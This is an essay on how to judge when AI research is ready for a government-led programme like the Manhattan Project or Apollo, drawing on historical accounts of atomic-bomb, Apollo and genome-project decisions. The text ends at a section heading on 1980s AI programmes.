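# Judging When AI Research Is Ready for a Large National Programme

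## What a national AI programme is and what "ready" means

A national AI programme is a large effort to develop advanced AI, directed or coordinated by one or more governments. The usual models are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and the Apollo programme, which put astronauts on the Moon. The comparison has become common in Washington. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), a critical essay on nuclear analogies, cites Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. How much such a programme would achieve depends a good deal on when it starts. A government may spend heavily and get nothing if it starts before researchers understand the problem, or change little if private firms have already done most of the work. Here, a field is ready when a very large increase in resources would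 greatly shorten the time to a stated goal.

Most proposals aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans across all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. Definitions differ in how much capability they require. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) asks for the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, while the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in its *2024 Report to Congress*, wanted systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Whether a given system counts as AGI can therefore depend on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. He tested it against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and found that it held only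 under definitions that measure task performance. He did all the scoring himself, so the exercise is more an illustration of the problem than a measurement of it.

### Forms a programme could take

Governments can organise such an effort in several ways. A state can build the system in its own laboratory. It can pool private firms' computing power and run a single project on it, or fund a consortium of companies and coordinate their work. Several states can also set up an international body; Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* focuses mainly on a coalition of democratic countries that includes the United States. When Bostrom (2025) compared the main models in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, he knew of no national government or international organisation that was publicly running a frontier AGI effort.

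Two attempts to pin the idea down are worth having side by side, because they pick out different things. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, define a national project by three features:

1. The US government initiates it.
2. It consolidates private-sector AI resources, such as computing.
3. Its investment in computing reaches a share of US GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak.

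Berg and Ho leave open how secret the project would be and how far it would rely on private companies.

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, a forecasting study by Anderson-Samways and Delaney for the think tank IAPS, defines a project as government-led only if the government decides when to start and stop developing the model and also acquires the finished model. A company's training run would not qualify if the White House received daily reports on it and could halt it but never did, and the company then deployed the system as it liked, because the government would never acquire the model. A law requiring companies to hand over a copy of any militarily important model would not make their projects government-led either, because the companies would still run the development.

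A project can meet one definition and fail another. A contractor that builds a model for the government on its own machines would satisfy Anderson-Samways and Delaney without any pooling of private resources. A government that gathers several firms' chips into one project but leaves a company in control of the model could satisfy Berg and Ho while failing the control test. An estimate of what pooled computing would achieve is therefore little help in predicting what a state laboratory could achieve starting from nothing.

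Anderson-Samways and Delaney also asked which form was likely. Eleven participants, six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, imagined that an AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold first appears in the United States by 2035. On average they gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would have built it. A government-led consortium accounted for 14 percentage points of that total, a single private contractor for 9, a government laboratory for 4, the nationalisation of a company midway through the work for 4, and legal compulsion of a company for 3. The group was small, its average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%, and three hours of discussion barely changed anyone's estimate. Even so, the participants thought a government laboratory, the form closest to the popular picture of the Manhattan Project, was among the least likely.

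The state can use compulsion without taking ownership. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a literal reading of the Defense Production Act, which gives the US president powers over industrial production, may let the government centralise development. Whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts is contested.

Some efforts that borrow the language of the Manhattan Project apply AI or coordinate policy rather than try to build advanced AI. The Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department, applies AI to scientific research, and federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to it (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). An essay in the Hamiltonian Journal describes the mission as a scientific platform for government laboratories and argues for raising it into a national project to develop AGI. The US "Super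 Intelligence Force" coordinates government strategy and has 120 days to deliver a report on risks and standards (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Programmes that apply AI can succeed with existing models, so their success or failure is weak evidence on whether a push to AGI would work.

### Surface area and the runway

The most developed account of readiness for AI is *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a short conference paper in which Levin and Maas (2020) ask how anyone could tell when AGI is one Manhattan Project away. They begin with the "surface area" of a problem, which is how far researchers can divide it into parts that many people and machines can work on at once.

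A problem with a small surface area may need a series of abstract breakthroughs, each dependent on the last, and only a handful of people may be able to make them. Hiring a thousand more researchers does little to help. A problem with a large surface area has well-defined sub-problems that separate teams can work on in parallel, so extra money produces extra progress.

Levin and Maas illustrate this with the atomic bomb. They think that if the US government had devoted 40% of GDP to military uses of nuclear physics from 1932, about a hundred times the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak, it would probably still have had no working bomb by 1935. The basic science was too immature. Nobody had yet divided the task into enrichment, metallurgy, explosive lenses and the other problems that engineers later worked on, so officials in 1932 would not have known what to buy, whatever their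 budget.

This thought experiment deals with an easy case. It argues convincingly that money can come too early, but it doesn't help identify the year in which money would have begun to work. For that, Levin and Maas treat surface area as something that grows as a field matures. At one extreme they put AI before Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, when no one had formulated the problem and funding was close to irrelevant. At the other is a future in which every scientific question has been answered and the only remaining work is to build the hardware or supply the data. Between the two there may be a "runway", a period when researchers have made the key theoretical breakthroughs and formulated the remaining questions well enough for a massively funded engineering project to reach AGI.

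Levin and Maas call such a project a sprint. By their rough estimate, it would have ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects and would shorten work that would otherwise take more than a decade to between three and a half years (the length of the Manhattan Project) and eight years (the length of Apollo). A government could spread the work over many places or quietly support private firms, so it would not need a secluded site in the desert.

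They also allow that the runway may never come. In 2020 they saw three possibilities:

- The field was approaching the runway but still needed more basic research. They thought this the most likely.
- The field was already on it, because making existing systems much larger would be enough, and governments either had not noticed or had begun in secret.
- There would be no runway. One last discovery, nearly free to implement, would suddenly turn existing technology into AGI, and at no point beforehand would a huge budget have helped much.

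Levin and Maas rate the third possibility as surprising, since the atomic bomb, the Moon landing, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider all needed large-scale engineering. But these are all cases that people remember as great projects, which weakens the comparison, because a discovery that didn't need such a project would not have made the list.

Readiness also depends on what others are already doing, as well as on the science. Levin and Maas assumed that private companies could not afford a sprint on this scale. If companies come to spend that much themselves, a government may have little left to add even if the surface area of the problem is large.

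To judge how near the runway is, Levin and Maas propose six criteria:

- **Roadmapped sub-problems:** researchers can list the problems whose separate solutions would together produce AGI.
- **Production function:** they can estimate how performance grows with computing, data, training time and other inputs.
- **Capital intensiveness:** progress depends more on what money can buy in quantity than on rare human insight.
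- **Parallelism:** teams can pursue several approaches to the likely bottlenecks at the same time.
- **Feedback speed:** researchers can test an approach and learn from the result quickly.
- **Behaviour of key actors:** laboratories, investors and governments act as though they could put far more money to good use.

Levin and Maas call these criteria "admittedly still rough". They give no threshold for any of them and no rule for when they conflict. They argue that if the criteria were fully concrete, everyone would already know how close the runway was. The criteria also overlap. Researchers who have measured a field's production function well will usually know how far capital drives its progress, so favourable results on both criteria may be little more evidence than a favourable result on one. The behaviour of key actors is a different kind of evidence, because it reflects what well-informed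 people seem to believe about the problem, and they may be wrong.

### Three questions that often run together

People arguing about a national AI programme tend to mix up three questions: whether the research goal can be achieved, whether a programme would speed it up, and whether a government should launch one.

Feasibility is a scientific question about whether methods that researchers have, or could soon have, would lead to the goal within a stated period. A goal can be feasible even if a large programme would barely help to reach it. If AGI required only a single cheap discovery, for example, it would be feasible, but a vast programme would do almost nothing to bring it closer.

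A programme's effect on speed is the difference between the date it would reach the goal and the date the goal would be reached anyway. Berg and Ho estimate that a US project could bring the growth of training runs forward by about two years, and that merely consolidating existing computing in one organisation would gain about one. Their estimate concerns the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, so it implies an earlier date for AGI only if computing is what holds AGI back. It also assumes ample investment and political support. Berg and Ho point out that very large training runs need preparatory experiments, which take time whatever the budget. They say they are neither recommending nor predicting a national project.

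Whether to launch a programme also depends on values and alternatives. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than the status quo would. Bostrom prefers companies with shareholders around the world, partly because a nationalised US project would exclude about 96% of humanity from ownership and influence. Forethought holds that whether an international project is desirable depends on the realistic alternatives. Someone who accepts that AGI is feasible could oppose a programme because it would bring AGI sooner.

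The questions are hard to separate in practice because a belief about one changes the answers to the others. Levin and Maas describe how this could happen between rival states. Once officials think their own country could sprint to AGI, they may reason that the other side could too, and begin at once even though they are unsure the field is ready. A belief that the field is ready could start a race as easily if it is mistaken as if it is correct.

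### Starting too early and starting too late

A premature launch is the start of a programme before the field is ready. Levin and Maas give the Strategic Computing Initiative as an example. DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on it from 1983 to 1993 in pursuit of what people would now call AGI, with only a primitive idea of what that would require. They think DARPA had in effect wrongly judged that it was on the runway. They argue that such failures do not prove every later attempt will fail, and that even if nine sprints out of ten came too early, the tenth would make the possibility worth taking seriously. This is a good reason for other people to prepare for a sprint, but a much weaker reason for a government to fund one, because the government cannot tell at the outset whether its own sprint is too early.

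A late launch is one that happens after most of the programme's added effect has gone. Participants in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop thought a government might launch late because AI could quickly pass a threshold that doesn't attract attention, and officials might not act in time. Unlike a bomb test, which is hard to miss, the week in which AI systems begin to speed up AI research tenfold might pass without any public event.

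Both terms depend on the goal, so a claim that a launch is early or late is incomplete unless it names one. Suppose private firms are a few months from a system that speeds up AI research tenfold. A programme to build that system would be late. A programme launched at the same time to build the commission's AGI, which surpasses the best human minds at every task, might be well timed, or premature if AGI needed ideas that nobody had yet had.

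Starting too early is also easier to recognise afterwards than starting too late, because a premature programme misses its milestones. A late one may appear to succeed, because the technology arrives on schedule and people credit the programme. To detect that mistake, an evaluator has to estimate when the technology would have arrived without the programme.

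## How the atomic bomb came to be judged feasible, 1933 to 1942

The Manhattan Project followed three years of smaller decisions, in which scientists and officials decided how much to spend, often with little evidence. Many of their papers survive, so we can check what they knew at each date, what they were guessing and who decided. A thought experiment by Levin and Maas suggests that 1932 was too early for a crash programme, and the surviving papers give some idea of when it stopped being too early.

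### From an idea to a $6,000 grant

In September 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of a possible way to release the energy of the atomic nucleus. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. Because neutrons carry no electric charge, they can enter a nucleus that would repel a proton. Szilard reasoned that if an element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the reaction would grow by itself. No one yet knew which element would do this. Enrico Fermi split uranium in Rome in 1934 while bombarding one element after another with neutrons, but did not realise it.

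In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium nuclei broke into two roughly equal parts when neutrons hit them. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated that each split, which Frisch named fission, released a great deal of energy. Physicists soon found that it released neutrons too. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history for the US Department of Energy, describes how the news reached American physicists in January 1939 and how quickly they turned to the possibility of a chain reaction. They now knew which element to study, but not whether ordinary uranium would sustain a reaction or which of its isotopes (forms of an element that differ in weight) was splitting.

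That summer Szilard helped Albert Einstein draft a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb was conceivable and that Germany might be working on one. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt well, presented the letter to him on 11 October 1939. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, which met on 21 October. On 1 November it recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. The government provided its first money, $6,000, in February 1940.

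Fermi and Szilard, by then at Columbia University, wanted these materials for a "pile", a large stack of uranium and graphite in which the graphite slows neutrons, making them more likely to cause further fissions. A working pile could produce power but would be far too big to serve as a bomb. Scientists complained, with some reason, that the committee was moving too slowly, but in 1939 nobody had a bomb design that a larger grant could have funded.

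By March 1940 John Dunning at Columbia and Alfred Nier at Minnesota had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235, which makes up only one part in 140 of natural uranium. A bomb would need fast neutrons, because a slower reaction would blow the metal apart before releasing much energy. Nobody could test whether fast neutrons would sustain a reaction in uranium-235, because nobody had enough of it. According to Gosling, a single instrument like Nier's would have taken 27,000 years to collect one gram.

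### Frisch and Peierls calculate a critical mass

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, had no samples to test, so they calculated what would happen in a lump of nearly pure uranium-235 (Frisch and Peierls, 1940, *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*). They assumed that a fast neutron hitting a nucleus almost always splits it and that each fission releases 2.3 neutrons. They also had to assume a fission cross-section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron, and used 10⁻²³ square centimetres. On these figures, a neutron travels an average of 2.6 cm before it hits a nucleus.

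A sphere is critical when fission produces neutrons exactly as fast as they escape through the surface. By their theory this happens at 0.8 of the average path:

critical radius = 0.8 × 2.6 cm ≈ 2.1 cm

A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams, so they suggested a kilogram or so for a bomb.

Frisch and Peierls greatly underestimated the critical mass of uranium-235. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms and traces the error to their guess at the cross-section, which was too high. Because mass grows with the cube of the radius, a roughly fourfold error in the radius made their estimate of the mass more than seventy times too small. Even so, Reed's earlier paper, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), judges their analysis fundamentally sound.

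The error also affected the conclusion less than its size suggests. Frisch and Peierls estimated that a plant with 100,000 separating tubes would produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, one kilogram would take ten days and the true figure, 46 kilograms, about fifteen months. The larger amount meant a longer wait or a larger plant, but a bomb was still feasible. In March 1940 British scientists gained a reason to think a bomb possible, and they learned which material to produce and which quantity to measure.

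### Four reviews in 1941

The British government set up a committee of physicists, code-named MAUD, to investigate the claim. Frisch and Peierls, as refugees, could only advise it. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported in July 1941 that its members had begun "with more skepticism than belief" but had changed their minds as the work went on. They thought a bomb with about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would be as destructive as 1,800 tons of TNT. They estimated that a plant to make a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would cost around £5 million, and that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, barring unforeseen problems.

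By then the committee had dropped the separation method that Frisch and Peierls favoured. It recommended gaseous diffusion, in which a uranium gas passes repeatedly through very fine barriers and the lighter isotope gets through slightly more easily.

Its members acknowledged that the largest gap in their case was that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale. Below the critical mass there is no explosion, so an experimenter cannot test a smaller version of the bomb. They thought any error in their estimate of the critical size was very unlikely to change their general conclusions. They also pointed out that the government could delay very large spending until engineers had tested a 20-stage model of the separation plant, provided that it began planning the factory at once.

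American reviewers had been answering a different question for Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime research organisation. He wanted to know whether uranium would be useful in a war that he expected America to join. The National Academy of Sciences' *Report of the Uranium Committee*, written in May 1941 by the physicist Arthur Compton and his colleagues, concentrated on the pile and cited Fermi's estimate that the graphite version had an even chance of success. It discussed bombs only in connection with slow neutrons and did not expect any before 1945. It advised spending heavily for six months and then holding another review, which might find that a large programme was justified or that the physicists were more useful elsewhere. Bush was disappointed by this report and by a second Academy review in July, which looked at the engineering and could promise no immediate applications.

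The MAUD draft reached Bush a few days later. It set out a definite plan for a bomb and came from scientists whom he and Roosevelt trusted. Gosling treats it as the turning point of the American effort. Bush asked Compton for a third report, this time on critical mass and destructive power.

On 6 November 1941 the National Academy of Sciences (1941) estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235. Compton's committee explained that the range was wide because the cross-section for fast neutrons was uncertain, and that it could hardly be narrowed until someone had separated a usable sample. The committee also argued that the exact figure within the range mattered little, because a bomb that needed more uranium would be more destructive. It estimated that bombs might be available in significant quantity within three or four years if the government put all possible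 effort into them, and that a separation plant would cost $50 million to $100 million.

Reed's modern value falls inside Compton's range, while 600 grams is far outside it. Compton's first report was also closer than MAUD's on timing, since the first bombs were ready in the summer of 1945. MAUD's report nevertheless did the most to persuade Washington, and it had the advantage of addressing the decision Bush had to make.

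### Committing before the proof

On 9 October 1941, before Compton's third report was ready, Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to move as fast as possible on research and development, to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, and to come back before starting production. Compton's findings went to the White House on 27 November. Roosevelt returned them on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, with a handwritten "OK".

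In the spring the scientists running the programme had to choose how to make the explosive material. They had four candidates:

- **Gaseous diffusion**, the British choice.
- **The centrifuge**, which spins uranium gas so that the heavier isotope moves outwards.
- **Electromagnetic separation**, which bends a beam of uranium atoms in a magnetic field, the lighter ones more sharply.
- **The pile**, which turns uranium-238 into plutonium. Glenn Seaborg had identified this new element at Berkeley in early 1941 and found one of its isotopes 1.7 times as likely to fission as uranium-235.

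On 23 May 1942 they recommended pushing all four methods towards production. According to Gosling, they did so because they could not pick a front-runner and had plenty of money. They thought that backing the wrong method might lose them the war, while the extra plants would cost only money. They pursued four methods because nobody knew which would work, though the effort also showed that many teams could work on the problem at once.

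The next six months brought mixed news. Robert Oppenheimer's theoretical group at Berkeley concluded that a bomb would need about twice as much material as estimated six months earlier. The centrifuges kept breaking under their own vibration. In October James Conant, the chemist who advised Bush, called the method the "weakest horse", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, and its supporters fought hard to prevent its cancellation. A year earlier Compton's committee had named two methods that seemed "definitely adequate", the centrifuge and gaseous diffusion. The Columbia team working on gaseous diffusion had still not produced any uranium-235, because nobody could make a suitable barrier. DuPont, the chemical company that the Army wanted to run the plutonium plant, thought mass production by 1945 was possible but unlikely.

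General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge from September, went ahead regardless. On 12 November the committee supervising him cancelled the centrifuge and decided to take the other three methods to full scale without pilot plants. On 1 December Groves told DuPont to start design and construction. At 3:20 the next afternoon, Fermi's pile under the stands of a Chicago sports field produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, at a power of half a watt.

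The order to DuPont was less reckless than it looks from the dates, because smaller piles at Columbia and Chicago had given steadily better results and calculations indicated that the full one would work. If it had failed, the two uranium methods would have remained. Roosevelt approved full-scale construction on 28 December. Gosling considers that approval inevitable by then, because most of the essential commitments dated from January. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Bush had guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million. The final cost was about $2 billion.

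### What was settled at launch, and what was not

| Question | Position in December 1942 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Can uranium sustain a chain reaction? | Shown on 2 December, one day after the order to DuPont | Production piles made plutonium |
| How much uranium-235 does a bomb need? | Calculable, but the estimate had recently doubled | About 46 kg for a bare sphere, on modern values |
| Will fast neutrons make it explode? | Strong theoretical case, no full test possible | The Hiroshima bomb worked |
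| Which method will yield enough material? | Three in hand, none proven at scale | Both uranium and plutonium bombs were ready by August 1945 |
| Can a gun assemble a plutonium bomb? | Widely assumed | No: Los Alamos dropped the design in 1944 |

Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project* dates the essentials of the theory to about the summer of 1942 and describes the rest as mainly engineering. That is fair for the uranium bomb, but work on the plutonium bomb ran into physical effects that nobody had measured.

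The simplest way to set off an atomic bomb is to fire one piece of material into another with a gun, so that two harmless pieces become one critical mass. The pieces must meet quickly, because a stray neutron can start the reaction early and make the bomb "fizzle". Uranium atoms occasionally split on their own and release such neutrons. Compton's committee calculated that a 7-kilogram bomb would allow two ten-thousandths of a second for assembly if all the spontaneous fission seen in natural uranium came from uranium-235, and 140 times longer if uranium-238 were equally prone to it, but could not tell which was right.

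Physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, planned to use a gun for plutonium as well. In the spring of 1944 Emilio Segrè's group there tested the first plutonium from a production-type reactor and found far more spontaneous fission than in the tiny earlier samples from a cyclotron. Longer exposure to neutrons had created a second isotope, plutonium-240, which fissioned spontaneously so often that no practical gun could bring the pieces together in time. Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, abandoned the design in July and reorganised the staff around implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides at once. Implosion had until then been a secondary line of work. The first test followed a year later, in New Mexico in July 1945.

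So a field can be ready and still have a serious failure ahead of it. This failure threatened to make the whole plutonium investment useless. The project survived because it had a separate uranium bomb to fall back on and a large expert staff who could change direction within weeks. The failure also shows that the roadmap was not fully complete. Explosive lenses, the shaped charges that made implosion work, are on Levin and Maas's list of sub-problems, but the production plans of December 1942 did not include them.

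### Why Germany decided otherwise

German scientists had discovered fission, and from spring 1940 they had much of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin for uranium research. The MAUD Committee expected any capable physicist to think of the same line of reasoning it had followed. Yet in early 1942 German Army Ordnance, which had run the work, concluded that the research would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war and handed control to civilian research bodies. An Ordnance report that February put the material needed for a bomb at roughly 10 to 100 kilograms, close to Compton's range. In June Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theoretical physicist, briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Speer wrote in his memoirs that the physicists later told him to expect nothing for three or four years, and that he dropped the idea of a bomb because the war would be over by then.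 Work towards a reactor continued with modest funding.

Compton had given Roosevelt the same three or four years.

Historians disagree about why Germany made this choice. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the Allied mission that investigated the project, argued in 1947 that Nazi interference and their own complacency had led the physicists into scientific mistakes. Thomas Powers, in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), argued that Heisenberg did not want Hitler to have a bomb and steered officials away from one. Paul Lawrence Rose (1998) thought that Heisenberg was willing to build a bomb but wrongly believed that it would need tons of uranium-235. Mark Walker (1989), working from the project's records, attributed the decision to a reasonable forecast by Ordnance that the industrial effort would outlast the war.

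Rose cites secret British recordings of the captured physicists in August 1945, on which Heisenberg at first spoke of about a ton. But the Ordnance estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms makes it hard to blame the decision of 1942 on that error. Powers relies on what Heisenberg and his friends said after the war, when they had reasons to say it. Walker's explanation fits the documents best, though it does not rule out a lack of enthusiasm among the scientists. If he is right, the German and American governments had similar estimates but differed over how long the war would last and how much industry they could spare. Britain had made the best case for the bomb but also lacked the resources to build it in wartime. Scientific readiness did not settle the decision in any of the three countries.

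### How far the comparison with AI holds

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) makes the best-known case against the analogy. Its main point is that by 1942 the project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, whereas AI researchers do not understand the principles behind intelligence, natural or artificial. The bomb was also a tightly constrained problem with an unmistakable test of success, which general intelligence lacks. The other three differences concern the project's circumstances. Refugee scientists had gathered in the United States, where the government could direct them to a single goal. The project's funding was unprecedented, at about $30 billion in today's terms. Fear of a Nazi bomb also gave everyone the same reason to hurry.

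Martin and Halina somewhat overstate how finished the physics was, as the plutonium gun shows, but the contrast with AI in 2019 was real. The following year, Levin and Maas accepted that AGI research was less mature than nuclear physics had been just before the Manhattan Project, but replied that such differences "need not remain true forever", since the nuclear roadmap had only become clear by 1942. The chronology supports their reply. In early 1939 a critic could have made nearly the same objection to a bomb project, because there was no agreed design, no known critical mass and no way to separate the material. Within three years physicists had an answer, or several candidate answers, to each problem.

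The difference in funding between AI and the Manhattan Project has narrowed. In 2019 Martin and Halina saw no AI project with funding near the Manhattan Project's scale, but by October 2026 the historian Adam Tooze was complaining of too much finance. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) argues that political economy separates AI from the bomb. He describes today's dangerous technologies as products of "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering", and repeats a colleague's remark that stopping the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. In his newspaper column on the same theme, he calls the wartime project a model of state-run industrial policy and traces AI to the commercial logic of search engines and advertising. He also thinks the analogy with the bomb is comforting because people know how that story ended.

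This difference won't disappear as the science matures. A government that launched a bomb project in 1942 was creating an industry, while a government that launches an AI programme now has to take over, pay or compete with an existing industry. An article in Mint makes a similar contrast, but it gives the officials of 1942 too much credit when it adds that the government understood the science it was overseeing. They committed themselves before anyone had produced a chain reaction, and the first Army officer in charge knew no nuclear physics.

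Gibbons, writing in September 2026, is more concerned with how the analogy affects policy. She finds it useful in one respect, as a warning about concentrated power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a powerful model. But the harm from a model comes later, when users turn it to malicious ends. She wants to give the government time to deal with such threats, whereas officials who invoke the Manhattan Project usually want to go faster. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* reports that the order creating the Genesis Mission describes it as "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. Gibbons's objection could be right even if AI is technically ready for a crash programme, and it gives little reason to think that AI isn't ready.

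The most important difference for judging readiness is that AGI has no known equivalent of a critical mass. Frisch and Peierls were wrong by a factor of more than seventy, but they were still estimating a definite quantity, the amount of uranium-235 a bomb needed. Compton's committee put that amount between 2 and 100 kilograms and argued that a bomb was worth building at either limit. To make an equally strong case for AGI, someone would have to name the missing ingredient, put limits on how much of it AGI requires, and show that the programme would still make sense at the upper limit.

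## What other large research programmes show about timing

The decision to build the atomic bomb is a single case, and wartime fear shaped it. Five later programmes allow a broader comparison. Apollo and the Human Genome Project reached their best-known goals. The other three fell well short of theirs but still produced something useful: Japan's Fifth Generation project and the US Strategic Computing Initiative, both AI programmes of the 1980s, and the European Union's Human Brain Project.

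| Programme | Goal | State of the science at launch | Money and years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (US) | Land people on the Moon and bring them back before 1970 | Rockets flying and larger engines in development; effects of long weightlessness unknown | $25.8 billion, 1960–1973 | Six landings, the first in July 1969 |
| Human Genome Project (international) | Map and sequence about 3 billion units of DNA | Sequencing worked, but was far too slow and expensive | About $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars from the US, 1990–2003 | Sequence essentially finished two years early |
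| Fifth Generation (Japan) | Computers that reason from stored knowledge | Logic programming worked on small problems | About ¥54 billion, 1982–1992 | Working prototypes, little commercial use |
| Strategic Computing (US) | Machine intelligence for military use | Expert systems worked in narrow fields | About $1 billion, 1983–1993 | No general machine intelligence; advances in parallel computing |
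| Human Brain Project (EU) | Simulate the human brain and build tools to study it | Models of small pieces of rodent brain; no agreed theory | About €607 million, of which €406 million from the EU, 2013–2023 | No simulated human brain; atlases and shared research tools |

### Apollo: a list of unknowns with dates attached

In December 1960 a panel of President Eisenhower's science advisers estimated that landing people on the Moon would cost $26 billion to $38 billion, on top of $8 billion for the first stages of Apollo. Eisenhower thought this was far too much. Less than two months later a small group under George Low, who ran human spaceflight at NASA headquarters, finished a more optimistic plan, which appears in NASA's *Project Apollo*, a collection of original documents. They wrote that "no invention or breakthrough is believed to be required" for a safe landing.

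The rest of the plan was more cautious. Low's group admitted that they could not yet foresee all the major problems. They named two that might change the whole spacecraft, the effects of long weightlessness on people and the amount of radiation shielding a crew would need. As far as they knew, no one had been weightless for more than one minute in a crewed flight. For each unknown, they identified flights that should resolve it before engineers had to finalize the design, and most of these flights were already planned. They expected to have the basic information within three to five years. The F-1 engine, with 1.5 million pounds of thrust, was already in development and due to be ready by the end of 1965.

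The plan did not persuade President Kennedy, who in March 1961 declined to restore the money for the Apollo spacecraft. On 12 April, the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit, and Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson whether America could win any contest in space. NASA's deputy head, Hugh Dryden, in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, saw no chance of being first with a space laboratory but some chance of being first to land people on the Moon, perhaps in 1967. He also gave a reason to think that more money would speed up the work. Most NASA projects ran a single shift with some overtime, largely because funds, staff and facilities were short. He made an exception for projects still in early design, where people working different shifts would find it hard to exchange ideas.

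Wernher von Braun, who led NASA's rocket development, told Johnson that a Moon landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as the Soviet ones. The Soviets probably didn't have such a rocket either, so America would not start far behind. On 28 April, Johnson reported to Kennedy in *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961) that neither country could yet make the trip, but that the United States might do so first, by 1966 or 1967. Kennedy announced the goal to Congress on 25 May. The engineering had hardly changed since March, but Kennedy now placed more value on beating the Soviet Union.

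NASA still did not know how it would get to the Moon. *Project Apollo*, the historian John Logsdon's introduction to the documents, quotes Kennedy's science adviser complaining six months after the speech that none of the crucial hardware had got beyond the study phase. Low's group had considered launching six or seven Saturn rockets to assemble or refuel a spacecraft in Earth orbit, or building a much larger rocket, called Nova, to fly directly to the Moon. In 1962 NASA chose a third route, which was to use one large Saturn rocket and send a small lander down from lunar orbit. NASA was ready to start without a final design because it had several plausible ones, and the large engines would be useful in most of them.

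The cost estimates were much less reliable than the technical judgement. Low's group estimated $7 billion. Ten weeks later, according to Logsdon, Dryden told Kennedy that catching up with the Soviets might take a crash programme like the Manhattan Project and cost as much as $40 billion. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the final total at $25.8 billion. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* reports that NASA gave Congress a similar figure, $25.4 billion, in 1973. Low's group had correctly expected a landing between 1968 and 1971, but the programme cost nearly four times its estimate.

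### The Human Genome Project: cheaper methods first

The genome project began before scientists could do its main job, sequencing the human genome, at a reasonable price. The National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988) advised the United States to start mapping the genome immediately, which meant finding where genes and other markers lie along the DNA. It advised against starting to sequence the whole genome, which meant reading all of its roughly 3 billion units in order, because existing methods were too slow and too expensive.

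At the time, the longest continuous stretch anyone had sequenced was between 100,000 and 200,000 units, and the genome was at least 15,000 times longer. The committee wanted pilot projects to attempt stretches of about a million, partly to find out what would go wrong, such as whether repeated passages of DNA would make it impossible to put the pieces in the right order. It also wanted funders to favour work that could improve the scale or efficiency of some part of the process five- to tenfold. Several such improvements in succession would make the full sequence affordable.

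The committee recommended $200 million a year for 15 years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *$3-Billion Effort to Map Every Human Gene Sought*, the government was then spending about $30 million. The committee opposed building one or a few large sequencing centres and preferred competing groups, because competition would produce better methods and funders could move money to whichever groups did best.

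The Human Genome Project formally began in 1990. BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996) reported that large-scale human sequencing was starting with a pilot study, in which six centres would share $60 million over three years and sequence about 3% of the genome in the first two. If that worked, the project would expand and finish by 2005. It finished in 2003, although the sequence still had gaps that other researchers took until 2022 to close. Celera, a private company, had begun competing in 1998 and pushed the public laboratories to go faster, so the finish date was not due to the public programme alone.

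In 1990 the field was ready to map the genome but not to sequence it in full. The programme closed that gap itself, and it could plan to do so because laboratories already knew how to sequence DNA and only needed to do it faster and more cheaply. The committee also expected the maps to justify their cost quickly by saving each laboratory the work of searching for its own genes, so the programme would have been useful even if it had never produced the full sequence.

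### Two AI programmes of the 1980s

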